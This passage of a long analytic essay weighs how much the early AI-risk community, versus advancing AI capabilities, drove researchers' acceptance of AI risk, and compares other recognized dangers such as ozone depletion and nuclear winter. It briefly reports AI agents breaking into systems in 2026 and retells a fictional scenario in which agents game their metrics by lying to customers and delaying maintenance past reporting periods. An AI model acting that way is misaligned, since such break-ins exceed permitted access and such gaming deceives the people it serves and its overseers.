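| A large influx in 2023 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Unexposed people are equally concerned | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% |
| Unexposed people are clearly less concerned | 0.4 | 0.9 | 31% |

Field's survey looks a little like the last row, since the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. But people who don't know a technical term may still have heard the warning, and concern could have led to knowledge rather than the reverse. We might therefore give Field's result a probability of 0.7 if capabilities were enough and 0.85 if the community was needed. On its own, the result would lower the probability that capabilities were enough from 50% to 45%. Together with the influx, it leaves that probability almost unchanged, at 52%.

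The influx is much stronger evidence against another view, that the early community would have won researchers over by patient argument whether or not AI improved. If that were true, the conversions could have come in any of the ten years after *Superintelligence*, so the chance of so many in the months after GPT-4 might be 0.1. If capabilities mattered, with or without the community's help, the chance might be 0.7. Someone who started with even odds between the two views would then be 88% confident that capabilities mattered. The newcomers are therefore good evidence that better AI was necessary for broad acceptance by 2023, but only slight evidence that it was sufficient.

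Evidence of how individuals became concerned could tell us more than another thousand signatures. Dated notes or emails might show that a researcher worked out the danger while experimenting with GPT-4, before reading anything about AI risk. A survey could ask people when and where they first heard that AI might escape human control, and when they began to believe it. It should include people who were never convinced. If 95% of both converts and skeptics had already heard the idea, exposure wouldn't explain who changed their mind, though it might still have been necessary for those who did.

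### The waves of 2025 and 2026

Later newcomers had less in common with the early community. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people signed the statement.

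These signers were not members of the early community. But the statement's organizer was also behind the March 2023 letter, and by late 2025 anyone who followed the news had come across the argument. The statement therefore shows that the concern could spread to people with very different politics, but it is little evidence of whether they would have developed it unprompted.

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a summary of an article for MIT Technology Review, describes interviews with 20 people who study or promote AI safety. By then, AI progress had disappointed some observers and policymakers seemed to have stopped listening, but the interviewees, including Hinton and Bengio, remained committed. If outsiders' concern depends on what AI appears able to do, we would expect it to fall when progress seems to slow. People who have accepted the argument have less reason to change their minds over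 a few disappointing months. The early community may have made a difference partly by keeping people at work on the problem when nothing alarming was in the news.

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 brought in more people. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a detailed account by one of them, who had read LessWrong for years and in 2022 found a long list of Yudkowsky's reasons for pessimism intellectually convincing. But the risk didn't feel real, and this person did little about it. The break-in made it feel real. ChatGPT had much the same effect on Bengio. Neither case shows how someone without the years of reading would have reacted.

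In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized another statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it in about a week. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had spent years dismissing fears of an AI takeover. They could agree about one company without agreeing about extinction, so this list is even weaker evidence of shared belief than the one from May 2023.

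The US midterm elections that month involved the largest group of all. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, and many voters were reacting to things they could see for themselves, such as electricity bills they blamed on data centers, or children talking to chatbots. Those worries would very likely have arisen without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and the voters were more independent of the early community than the scientists of 2023 had been. But most of the worries aren't about the risk of losing control of AI or of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. When politicians did talk about those dangers, they often relied on people from inside the AI companies, and AI safety groups provided some of the campaign money.

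## Did the people who warned about AI also speed it up?

The early community's warnings about AI were one reason Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Without those warnings, ChatGPT might have come out years later, and researchers in 2023 would have had much less to worry them. People who say that better AI would have alarmed researchers anyway usually assume that ChatGPT would still have come out in November 2022 without Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

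### Three companies

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that their institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder, Peter Thiel, at one of its conferences, and that they now regard such effects "with ambivalence or regret". *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, reports, citing Sebastian Mallaby's book about the company, that Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years and that Yudkowsky had never recommended a company to him before. But Thiel's colleague Luke Nosek did the most to bring about the investment. Jaan Tallinn invested in later rounds and, by his own account, ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

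Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The next year Altman wrote to Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) also points to a conference that the Future of Life Institute held earlier in 2015. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, signed an open letter on AI safety there. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

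In a February 2023 post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine about as versatile as a person) and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman helped make that decision, so he would know, but he may have exaggerated to annoy Yudkowsky, a critic who thought his company might kill everyone.

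Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's work on language models, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. He told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". He said he was glad that Anthropic focused on safety, but he also thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor might make everyone go faster.

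The early community also influenced the technology. OpenAI turned a program that predicts text into ChatGPT partly by having people compare its answers and training it to give the kind they preferred. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published an early version of this method in 2017, hoping it would help people tell machines what they wanted. *What just happened* argues that a small group of researchers nominally working on alignment did much to advance AI capabilities, especially by scaling up language models and helping to develop ChatGPT.

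OpenAI was founded partly because Altman wanted an alternative to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic partly because its founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. One introduction in 2010 could therefore have had very large effects, unless somebody else would have started a similar sequence a little later.

### Direct and total effects

The early community could affect recognition of AI risk in two ways. Its members wrote arguments, trained researchers and organized letters, which influenced what people thought of existing machines. They also helped start companies that built better machines, which alarmed people.

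The direct effect of the early community is the difference its absence would make if capabilities stayed on their actual course. The total effect is the difference its absence would make if capabilities could change too. Let R(*p*, *c*) be the date by which many AI researchers accept AI risk. Here *p* is 1 if the early community exists and 0 if it doesn't, *c*₁ is the path that AI actually followed, and *c*₀ is the path it would have followed without the community. Then:

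Direct effect = R(0, *c*₁) − R(1, *c*₁)

Total effect = R(0, *c*₀) − R(1, *c*₁)

Suppose that the early community brought systems as good as ChatGPT forward by three years. Suppose also that researchers who had never heard its arguments would have needed three years with such systems to become widely worried, instead of one. These numbers are invented, but they show how far apart the two answers can be:

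| History | Systems like ChatGPT | Broad acceptance by AI researchers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | End of 2022 | End of 2023 | None |
| No early community, same AI | End of 2022 | End of 2025 | 2 years (direct effect) |
| No early community, slower AI | End of 2025 | End of 2028 | 5 years (total effect) |

In this example, most researchers would have accepted the risk by the end of 2026 without the early community if capabilities are held fixed, but not if capabilities can change. Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about this, because one holds capabilities fixed and the other doesn't. Uncomfortably for the early community, the table also implies that its largest contribution to recognition was helping to build the machines that frightened people, since they account for three of the five years.

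The pace of AI matters less for the founding of the field. The earlier model estimates how long a substitute for the founders would have taken to appear. If ChatGPT had been released three years later, the expected delay in that model would rise only from 13.7 to 14.6 years, because most of the wait comes before ChatGPT's release either way.

The direct effect, which holds AI capabilities fixed, is easier to estimate, but estimating it means imagining a rather strange history. In that history, ChatGPT appears on the same day even though the people who founded OpenAI out of concern about AI never had that concern. Some other company has to make it, and that company's chief executive probably wouldn't sign a statement about extinction six months later. The companies would therefore differ in some ways even with capabilities held fixed.

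### Manheim's quiet history

In 2025 the researcher David Manheim wrote a short fictional history in which there are no early advocates. Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never worry, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still develop neural networks, but more slowly, and see them as tools for tasks like translation and placing ads.

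In this alternate history, the first large language models appear in 2021 as an obscure cloud service. Companies use them for customer support and purchasing, and nobody describes them as a step toward general intelligence. A model trained with as much computing power as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, arrives in 2025, and one as large as GPT-4 arrives in 2026.

AI systems fail, and people treat each failure as routine. A telecom company rewards its AI agent for closing customers' complaints quickly, so the agent tells customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologizes, and its suppliers sell it better monitoring. A hospital's agent tries to reduce nurses' questions by writing discharge plans in jargon that they copy without fully understanding. The hospital introduces a template. An agent that supervises warehouse robots postpones maintenance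 until just after each reporting period ends. Because these failures cost money, a few laboratories then begin to study why systems pursue the wrong objective.

Meanwhile, computers have kept getting cheaper, so companies can scale up very quickly once they notice that larger models work better. By 2028, AI has mostly caught up with a well-known forecast of superhuman AI in the late 2020s, and people have handed much of the economy to systems they don't understand. Manheim concludes that without the early community, AI would have started later and then advanced faster, with much less attention to safety.

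One reader replied that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much more like the real one. Different people would run different companies, AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025, and fewer people would be thinking about doom or working on alignment. The reader saw Yudkowsky as a catalyst who introduced founders to funders they might not otherwise have met, at a time when many other people were looking for similar deals.

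Manheim answered that technologies can stall when nobody is excited about them, as he said solar power did when people abandoned it for a couple of decades. He also doubted that companies like Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models, given their incentives. Another reader suggested that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, might have discovered the value of larger models, since users would want a companion that could also help with homework. If such a chatbot then drove people to suicide, the reader added, politicians might ask what values it had. The same reader later called this unlikely, given how little anyone had done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots.

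Manheim himself says his story isn't evidence, and it changes far more than the early community. In it, nobody founds anything like DeepMind or OpenAI. Hobbyists are the first to train much larger models on much more data. European regulators push ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips, to license its technology to other firms. The public hardly reacts to machines that can talk. Hinton and Russell never worry, which is a large part of what the story would need to explain. If each of these five developments had an even chance given the others, all five would occur only about 3% of the time.

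Manheim's scenario depends heavily on the change to ASML, because AI needs cheap chips to catch up so quickly. In his version of 2026, a model as large as GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of more than $100 million. Computing performance per dollar has tended to double every two or three years, so a three-year wait would make computing perhaps two to three times cheaper. The rest of the saving would have to come from better methods or a glut of chips, and a field with less money and excitement would probably have found better methods more slowly.

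The part about routine failures is more believable, since companies do patch products without asking what the faults have in common. But this part depends less on the pace of AI than on how people would have reacted to agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### How much sooner did ChatGPT arrive?

Legg was cautious when asked on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 how DeepMind had affected the pace of AI. "I think we have accelerated capabilities," he said, but he thought much of the progress would have happened before long anyway. DeepMind could take on bigger projects than university groups could, and AlphaGo changed some people's minds about AI. But the company had nothing to do with ImageNet, the image collection whose yearly contest helped attract investment to deep learning. Legg also said that researchers about to publish an idea often find that someone else has just had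 a very similar one.

He had an obvious reason to play down his company's part in a race, but his history supports him. Around 2001 he read a book by Ray Kurzweil and came to expect AGI to arrive in the 2020s. So at least one of DeepMind's founders didn't need Yudkowsky to tell him that AGI was possible, though he might have needed Yudkowsky's help to meet Thiel.

Google is the best evidence that someone else would have built a chatbot. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Google announced a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, a few months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and had another, LaMDA, by the summer of 2022. The public couldn't freely use either. Google might have kept such systems mostly to itself for years if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT.

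Building an AI system and releasing it affect recognition of the risk differently. Hinton tried PaLM inside Google, so he might have become worried without a public chatbot. Bengio changed his mind after using ChatGPT, and governments and newspapers reacted to a chatbot that millions of people could try. But Google trained PaLM two years after OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown how much scale improved language models, so even PaLM might have come later without OpenAI.

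If the early community had never existed, it seems most plausible that a widely available system like ChatGPT would have arrived one to three years later. The delay would have been about one year if other investors and founders had soon taken over most of the work, and three years is about what Manheim imagined. If the delay was one year and the other numbers in the table stay the same, the total effect falls from five years to three.

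### Credit and blame

Many people have accused the early community of bringing about what it feared. Salon (2024) argues that the people who warn most loudly of doom are disproportionately responsible for starting the race to build AGI. Landau-Taylor, a critic who doubts that AGI is close, says that he asked the head of Yudkowsky's institute and another leader about this danger in 2013. By his account, both already knew the argument that publicity could start an arms race and found it entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the danger. Some safety researchers share the criticism. In interviews reported in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), they named support for the leading AI companies, and the race that resulted, among the most common mistakes, though there was no consensus.

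In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that the warnings gave AI companies free publicity and made governments want the technology. He also thinks the warnings oversold what AI could do, a claim that has become hard to defend as AI has improved. But his point about publicity doesn't depend on that claim, because an accurate warning that something is extremely powerful can also make people want it.

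*What just happened* describes a pattern it calls "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people decide that an outcome is inevitable, conclude that it hardly matters whether they contribute, and then push the world toward it. Its main example is Altman's email to Musk. One commenter replies that Altman saw an opportunity for power and took it, in which case his talk of inevitability was an excuse. Tallinn has a better argument that his contribution hardly mattered. He says that Anthropic would have raised the money easily without him, perhaps on better terms. That is plausible for 2021, when investors were eager to fund AI companies, but much less plausible for DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took AGI seriously.

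Other commenters argue that the harm was hard to avoid, since any successful warning about AGI would have made some people want to build it first. Some also think that a leading company worried about AI takeover is better than the one that would otherwise have led. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant doubts that the movement made much difference, because customers don't want products that nobody understands and companies would have studied their models anyway.

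Anyone who accepts that last argument should give the early community little credit and little blame. Critics who say the warnings started a race must assume the opposite, that nobody else would have started one soon. They can also claim, without contradicting themselves, that others would have raised the alarm just as early, because finding an investor for DeepMind and writing about dangerous machines were separate activities. But they need separate evidence for each claim.

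People who think capabilities made recognition inevitable may mean the capabilities AI actually had in 2023. That claim is about the direct effect, and the early community's part in founding OpenAI doesn't refute it. But if they mean that researchers would have been alarmed by 2023 even without the early community, they also have to show that someone else would have released something like ChatGPT at nearly the same time. Admirers of the early community can count the alarm that followed ChatGPT as part of the community's influence only if they also count ChatGPT itself.

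Whether the acceleration did net harm depends on how much time it left to prepare between broad acceptance of the risk and the arrival of dangerous AI. The early community lengthened that period if it sped up acceptance by more years than it sped up dangerous AI. In the example, acceptance came five years sooner. If dangerous AI also comes three years sooner, people gain two years to prepare. If Manheim is right that a late start would have led to a rapid catch-up, dangerous AI comes hardly any sooner and they gain nearly five years. They lose time only if dangerous AI comes more than five years sooner. Even if they gain time overall, a race could still do harm by giving each company less time to test what it builds.

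## How did other dangers come to be recognized?

Scientists worried about ozone depletion, nuclear winter, genetic engineering, asteroid impacts and self-replicating machines before anyone had seen them do much harm. For each danger, we can ask who noticed it first and by what accident, whether someone else was reaching the same conclusion by another route, how much later it would have been noticed without the first person, and whether people had to see harm before they acted. These cases are mostly better documented than AI risk, though we can still only guess how long the delays would have been.

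### Spray cans and the ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. In 1971 the English scientist James Lovelock tested the air on a voyage from England to Antarctica and found a chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) along the whole route. CFCs are man-made gases that companies used in spray cans and refrigerators. Lovelock thought this one would be useful for tracing air currents, because it hardly reacts with anything. In 1973 he wrote that its presence posed "no conceivable hazard".

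The American chemist Sherwood Rowland learned of the measurements by luck. In *F. Sherwood Rowland*, an essay for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls looking for a new subject in 1970 and going to a conference in Salzburg. On the train to Vienna afterward, he shared a compartment with an official who organized workshops for chemists and meteorologists. The meeting led to an invitation to a workshop in Florida in January 1972, where he heard about Lovelock's voyage. Rowland knew that sunlight would eventually break the gas down high in the atmosphere, and he wondered what would happen then. When Mario Molina joined his laboratory in 1973, he was offered several projects and picked this one, which was the furthest from his own experience.

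Within three months they realized that the problem was serious. CFCs don't dissolve in rain or break down in the lower air, so they last for decades. When they drift up to about 25 or 30 km, strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is unchanged by the reaction, so it can destroy more ozone. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, estimated that each chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules, and industry was releasing about a million tons of CFCs a year. Molina and Rowland published the argument in 1974 in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*. A year later, two research groups sent up containers on balloons to sample the air and found that CFC concentrations fell with height much as the two chemists had calculated.

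Several other people were close to the same discovery. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the same chlorine reactions earlier in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. The Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a similar way. According to ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen*, he was already looking into chlorine compounds when Rowland and Molina's draft reached him in 1974. If Rowland had taken a different train, someone would probably have connected CFCs with ozone within one to three years. Nobel laureates often describe the accidents that led to their discoveries, but these accounts leave out how a rival would have made the same discovery.

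The delay could have been much longer if an earlier dispute over supersonic aircraft had not happened either. In the early 1970s governments and manufacturers planned large fleets of these planes, and Crutzen and Harold Johnston at Berkeley independently saw that the nitrogen oxides in their exhaust could damage the ozone layer. In the interview *Paul J. Crutzen* (Gräslund, 2000), Crutzen said that perhaps a handful of scientists had studied the ozone layer before that dispute, and that a lot of research money followed it. So Rowland and Molina had possible replacements partly because of the dispute. Many of Bostrom's possible replacements likewise came from the early community.

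The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone clearly due to them. Then, in May 1985, the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over its Halley Bay station had fallen from between 300 and 320 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. No model had predicted this, because scientists had not considered that ice particles in the very cold polar air would turn fairly harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later played down the ozone hole's influence on the talks because nobody had yet proved its cause, but it is hard to believe that the delegates ignored the hole.

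The survey had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, so it would have found the hole even if nobody had suspected CFCs, but explaining it would have been harder. Crutzen said it took three or four years to put the whole picture together, and scientists already had a decade of work on chlorine to draw on.

The case is also evidence that the spread of a technology isn't enough to make people notice its dangers. CFCs went on sale in the 1930s, and for some forty years hardly anyone asked where the gas ended up. Lovelock had the crucial measurements and saw no danger in them. People were also lucky that industry used chlorine, because bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, as Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture. If industry had used bromine instead, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere, in all seasons, by the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough to explain it.

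### Smoke after a nuclear war

Nuclear winter is the cold that would follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight. The historian Spencer Weart traces the idea in *Wintry Doom* (2022), part of the American Institute of Physics's history of climate science. In a 1956 study, the US Weather Bureau thought it conceivable that bombs could throw up enough dust to start an ice age, but it didn't publicize the study. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel compared the effect of a nuclear war on the climate with that of a large volcanic eruption and expected it to stay within the climate's normal range. A few critics objected that burning cities might pollute the air badly enough to drive humanity extinct. Most experts thought the subject deserved little attention.

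Around 1980 *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, asked several scientists to write about the environmental effects of nuclear war. Crutzen, who was one of them, at first meant to decline because he assumed that such a war would kill everyone several times over anyway. When he did start, he planned to study damage to the ozone layer (Müller, Pöschl and colleagues, 2023, *Paul J. Crutzen*). But he had recently been measuring smoke from forest fires in Brazil, and he wondered what the fires of a nuclear war would do to sunlight. He told Gräslund that the idea came to him "totally by chance". He and the American chemist John Birks published their article in 1982.

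It is less clear how much Crutzen and Birks claimed. Weart credits Crutzen with concluding that a nuclear war could plunge the world into a frozen twilight. *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023) says that Crutzen and Birks didn't comment on whether the smoke would warm or cool the ground. On that account, they identified the smoke, but other people worked out that it would cause a nuclear winter.

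Other scientists came to the problem by studying dust. Richard Turco and his colleagues had built a computer model of a dusty atmosphere to study the dinosaurs' extinction, and realized that nuclear explosions might raise comparable amounts of dust. James Pollack and Brian Toon had become interested in dust because a giant storm on Mars had cooled that planet's atmosphere. They all worked with the astronomer Carl Sagan, and in 1983 the group announced that smoke from burning cities could bring months or years of severe cold. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, got a similar result that year from a more elaborate climate model. *The Frosty Diplomacy of Nuclear Winter* (Turchetti, 2022) adds that several international projects had begun to touch on the environmental effects of nuclear war by 1980. Without *Ambio*'s invitation, the discovery would probably have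 come two to five years later, because Turco's group was working on dust and still needed someone to prompt it to consider smoke seriously.

People took nuclear winter seriously without ever having seen one. Ronald Reagan discussed it in an interview in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called it a great stimulus to act. Robock and colleagues argue that it helped end the arms race, but several of them did the research and so have a stake in that conclusion. Weart believes it influenced only some policymakers.

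Interest then faded. In 1986 two climate scientists argued that the result would be closer to a "nuclear fall", and after 1990 research nearly stopped for about fifteen years. When it resumed, better models showed smoke staying aloft for years, so the danger looked worse again. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still finds the most uncertainty in how much would burn and how societies would cope. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. A calculation can get presidents to notice a danger within three years, but most of them may stop thinking about it if there is nothing new to see.

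### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, took a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. She mentioned that Berg's group was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of the instructors, Robert Pollack, called Berg and asked what would happen if the bacteria got out. Berg was skeptical at first, but the colleagues he consulted couldn't rule out the danger, and he put off that part of the work.

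Other biologists soon raised concerns on their own. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, participants heard that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a much easier way to move genes into bacteria. Some immediately asked whether it was safe, and the participants voted to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. Berg then led a committee that in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules.

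Nobody had fallen ill. If Mertz had attended a different course, the new technique would probably still have led to a similar letter in 1973, although Berg might have been slower to lead the effort. The delay could hardly have been more than a year or two.

The molecular biologists who paused some of their recombinant DNA research in the 1970s are the best example of experts who raised an alarm as soon as their own technology came close to something dangerous. Their example suggests that AI researchers could have done the same. But biologists already knew that viruses and bacteria can kill people, and they would have been the first to catch anything that escaped. Their field was also small, and most of its laboratories depended on government grants, so a pause was fairly easy to organize. When AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2009, none of their experiments was about to endanger anyone,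 and they left mostly reassured. The molecular biologists' fears turned out to be largely unfounded, and the American government began relaxing its rules within a few years.

### A layer of clay and a comet on Jupiter

Walter Alvarez, a geologist, wanted to know how long a thin layer of clay in Italy had taken to form. It dated from the time when the dinosaurs died out. His father, the physicist Luis Alvarez, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust but arrives slowly and steadily in dust from space, so more iridium would mean that the clay had taken longer to form. With the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, they found about 30 times the background level, far too much to have come from the usual dust. In 1980 the four proposed that an asteroid about 10 km across had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to darken the sky and stop plants from growing.

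Luis and Walter Alvarez were trying to measure how long a layer of clay at the Cretaceous–Paleogene boundary took to form when they found evidence that an asteroid impact had caused the extinction of the dinosaurs. The Dutch geologist Jan Smit had been studying the same boundary in Spain, and he published a similar finding in the spring of 1980, although he knew of the Alvarez result by then. Other research was already drawing attention to the danger of impacts. By 1960 Eugene Shoemaker had shown that an impact made Meteor Crater in Arizona, and in the 1970s he and Eleanor Helin were searching for asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Without the Alvarezes, scientists would probably have arrived at the impact theory of the extinction within one to three years.

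Governments took longer. An asteroid passed fairly close to the Earth in 1989, and the next year Congress asked NASA to study the threat. In July 1994 pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth. That same week a committee of the House of Representatives moved to have NASA plan a search for large objects that might hit us. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across within ten years.

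The comet shows that people can respond to a demonstration of danger that hurts nobody. A break-in by an AI agent might be a similar demonstration if it did little damage. It would be less convincing, though, because engineers could blame the break-in on a badly configured test, whereas a comet that hits one planet could plainly have hit another.

### Nanotechnology had advocates too

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines small enough to build things atom by atom. If an assembler could copy itself, manufacturing would become very cheap. Drexler calculated that a machine that copied itself every thousand seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants in ten hours. If such machines escaped and could use plants and animals as raw material, they might destroy life on Earth, an outcome people called gray goo.

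Drexler had nearly everything the early AI risk community later had, including a detailed theory, a popular book, committed followers and the Foresight Institute, which he helped found in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. Bill Joy's 2000 article, which drew on Drexler, brought the danger of gray goo to a huge audience. But laboratories came nowhere near building an assembler. In 2004 Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and gray goo gradually became a joke. It is hard to name anyone who seriously warned of gray goo independently of Drexler, though science fiction writers had imagined swarms of tiny machines.

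The simplest explanation is that the technology hasn't been developed, and perhaps can't be. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, suggests that its advocates also hurt their own cause. He compares them with advocates of cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. Both groups appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and both were dismissive of scientists in neighboring fields, whose help they needed. Those scientists then shut them out. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels. Chemists and materials scientists got most of the US government's nanotechnology funding, and Drexler was largely excluded. Muehlhauser stresses that he doesn't know whether any of this made much difference.

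AI risk is a rough check on this, because its advocates had the same habits. Yudkowsky's institute also appealed to the public first, and he could be scathing about academic AI. Yet the field recovered from its bad start. By 2013 deep learning was succeeding, and there had been no similar progress on assemblers.

Many of the same people worried about both nanotechnology and AI, which makes the comparison closer still. In his 2002 paper on threats to human survival, Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Two decades later, governments were holding summits about AI and hardly anyone mentioned molecular assemblers. Advocacy can't explain most of that difference. The advocates did shift their efforts toward AI, but partly because AI was the technology that kept improving.

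### AI risk without deep learning

Suppose that neural networks had never worked well, and that in 2023 computers still could not hold a conversation or reliably recognize a cat. Yudkowsky's institute would probably still exist, and Bostrom might well have published *Superintelligence*, since both were working on the problem before deep learning succeeded. But Hinton and Bengio would have had no reason to revise their forecasts, and DeepMind would not have had AlphaGo. The chance that many AI researchers would have accepted AI risk by the end of 2023 seems well below 10%, even if the entire early community had been at work.

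AI risk would then have looked much like the worry about nanotechnology, with a few loyal donors, an annual conference and a reputation for eccentricity. It might have kept a little more academic respect, because philosophers can discuss superintelligence without a laboratory. Supporters of both ideas could point to examples in nature, since brains are intelligent and living cells copy themselves, but the worry about assemblers faded anyway.

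Nanotechnology had advocates but lacked the technology, so it shows that advocates were not enough, but not whether better technology would have been enough without them. CFCs are closer to that second case, and they spread for decades before anyone saw the danger. But CFCs are invisible gases that do their damage many kilometers up, so their danger may have been harder to notice than that of chatbots, which talk to their users.

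### How new fields grow

Muehlhauser had run Yudkowsky's institute and was working for Open Philanthropy when he wrote his case studies. He chose them partly because they resembled the field of AI risk as it was in 2016. He found that the obvious methods of building a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, have often worked. But fields differ greatly in how much of their growth came from such efforts rather than from outside events.

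In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on, and theologians and philosophers took them up. Foundations and other early funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on bioethics through the 1970s, and bioethicists were ready to advise when courts and government commissions wanted experts. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser's impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, though he admits it is hard to know.

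He also quotes the historian Robert Baker, who compares the United States with Europe. New medical technology was just as disruptive in Europe, but the British and Dutch medical societies had kept their authority over medical ethics, so bioethicists mattered much less. The questions came up in both places, and the doctors' earlier behavior determined who answered them. Similarly, AI researchers neglected the question of AI risk before 2016, and philosophers and bloggers took it up instead. If the researchers had done so themselves, people might have worried about AI just as much but hardly heard of Bostrom.

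Advocates of neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, waited for events to help their cause. In 1938, 26 thinkers met to discuss how to renew economic liberalism, and Friedrich Hayek later persuaded supporters to spend decades winning over academics and journalists. They had limited influence on policy until the 1970s, when high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing economic ideas and theirs were the ready alternative. The timing resembles that of AI risk in 2023. However, Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for neoliberalism's success may be that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them. Few companies stood to profit from warnings about AI in the same way.

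### Could slavery have lasted?

The best-known argument that a great moral change was not inevitable is about the abolition of slavery. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why the British campaign against the slave trade began in the 1780s, when many people in Britain had long disliked slavery and done nothing about it. He attributes much of the change to the American Revolution. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy over slavery, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the country and its empire were virtuous. Brown thinks that without the war the campaign might have come much later or failed.

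William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), arguing that a world with modern technology and widespread legal slavery was a real possibility. Slavery had existed in most large societies for thousands of years. It was still profitable when Britain abolished it in most of its empire in 1833, and the government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending. Britain then pressed other countries to follow.

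An economic objection comes from Eric Williams, who argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean colonies declined and industry came to matter more. Later historians, especially Seymour Drescher, showed that the plantations were doing well when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so the simple version of Williams's argument fails. Industrial economies, which need educated and mobile workers, might still have dropped slavery in time. But Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used forced labor in their industries.

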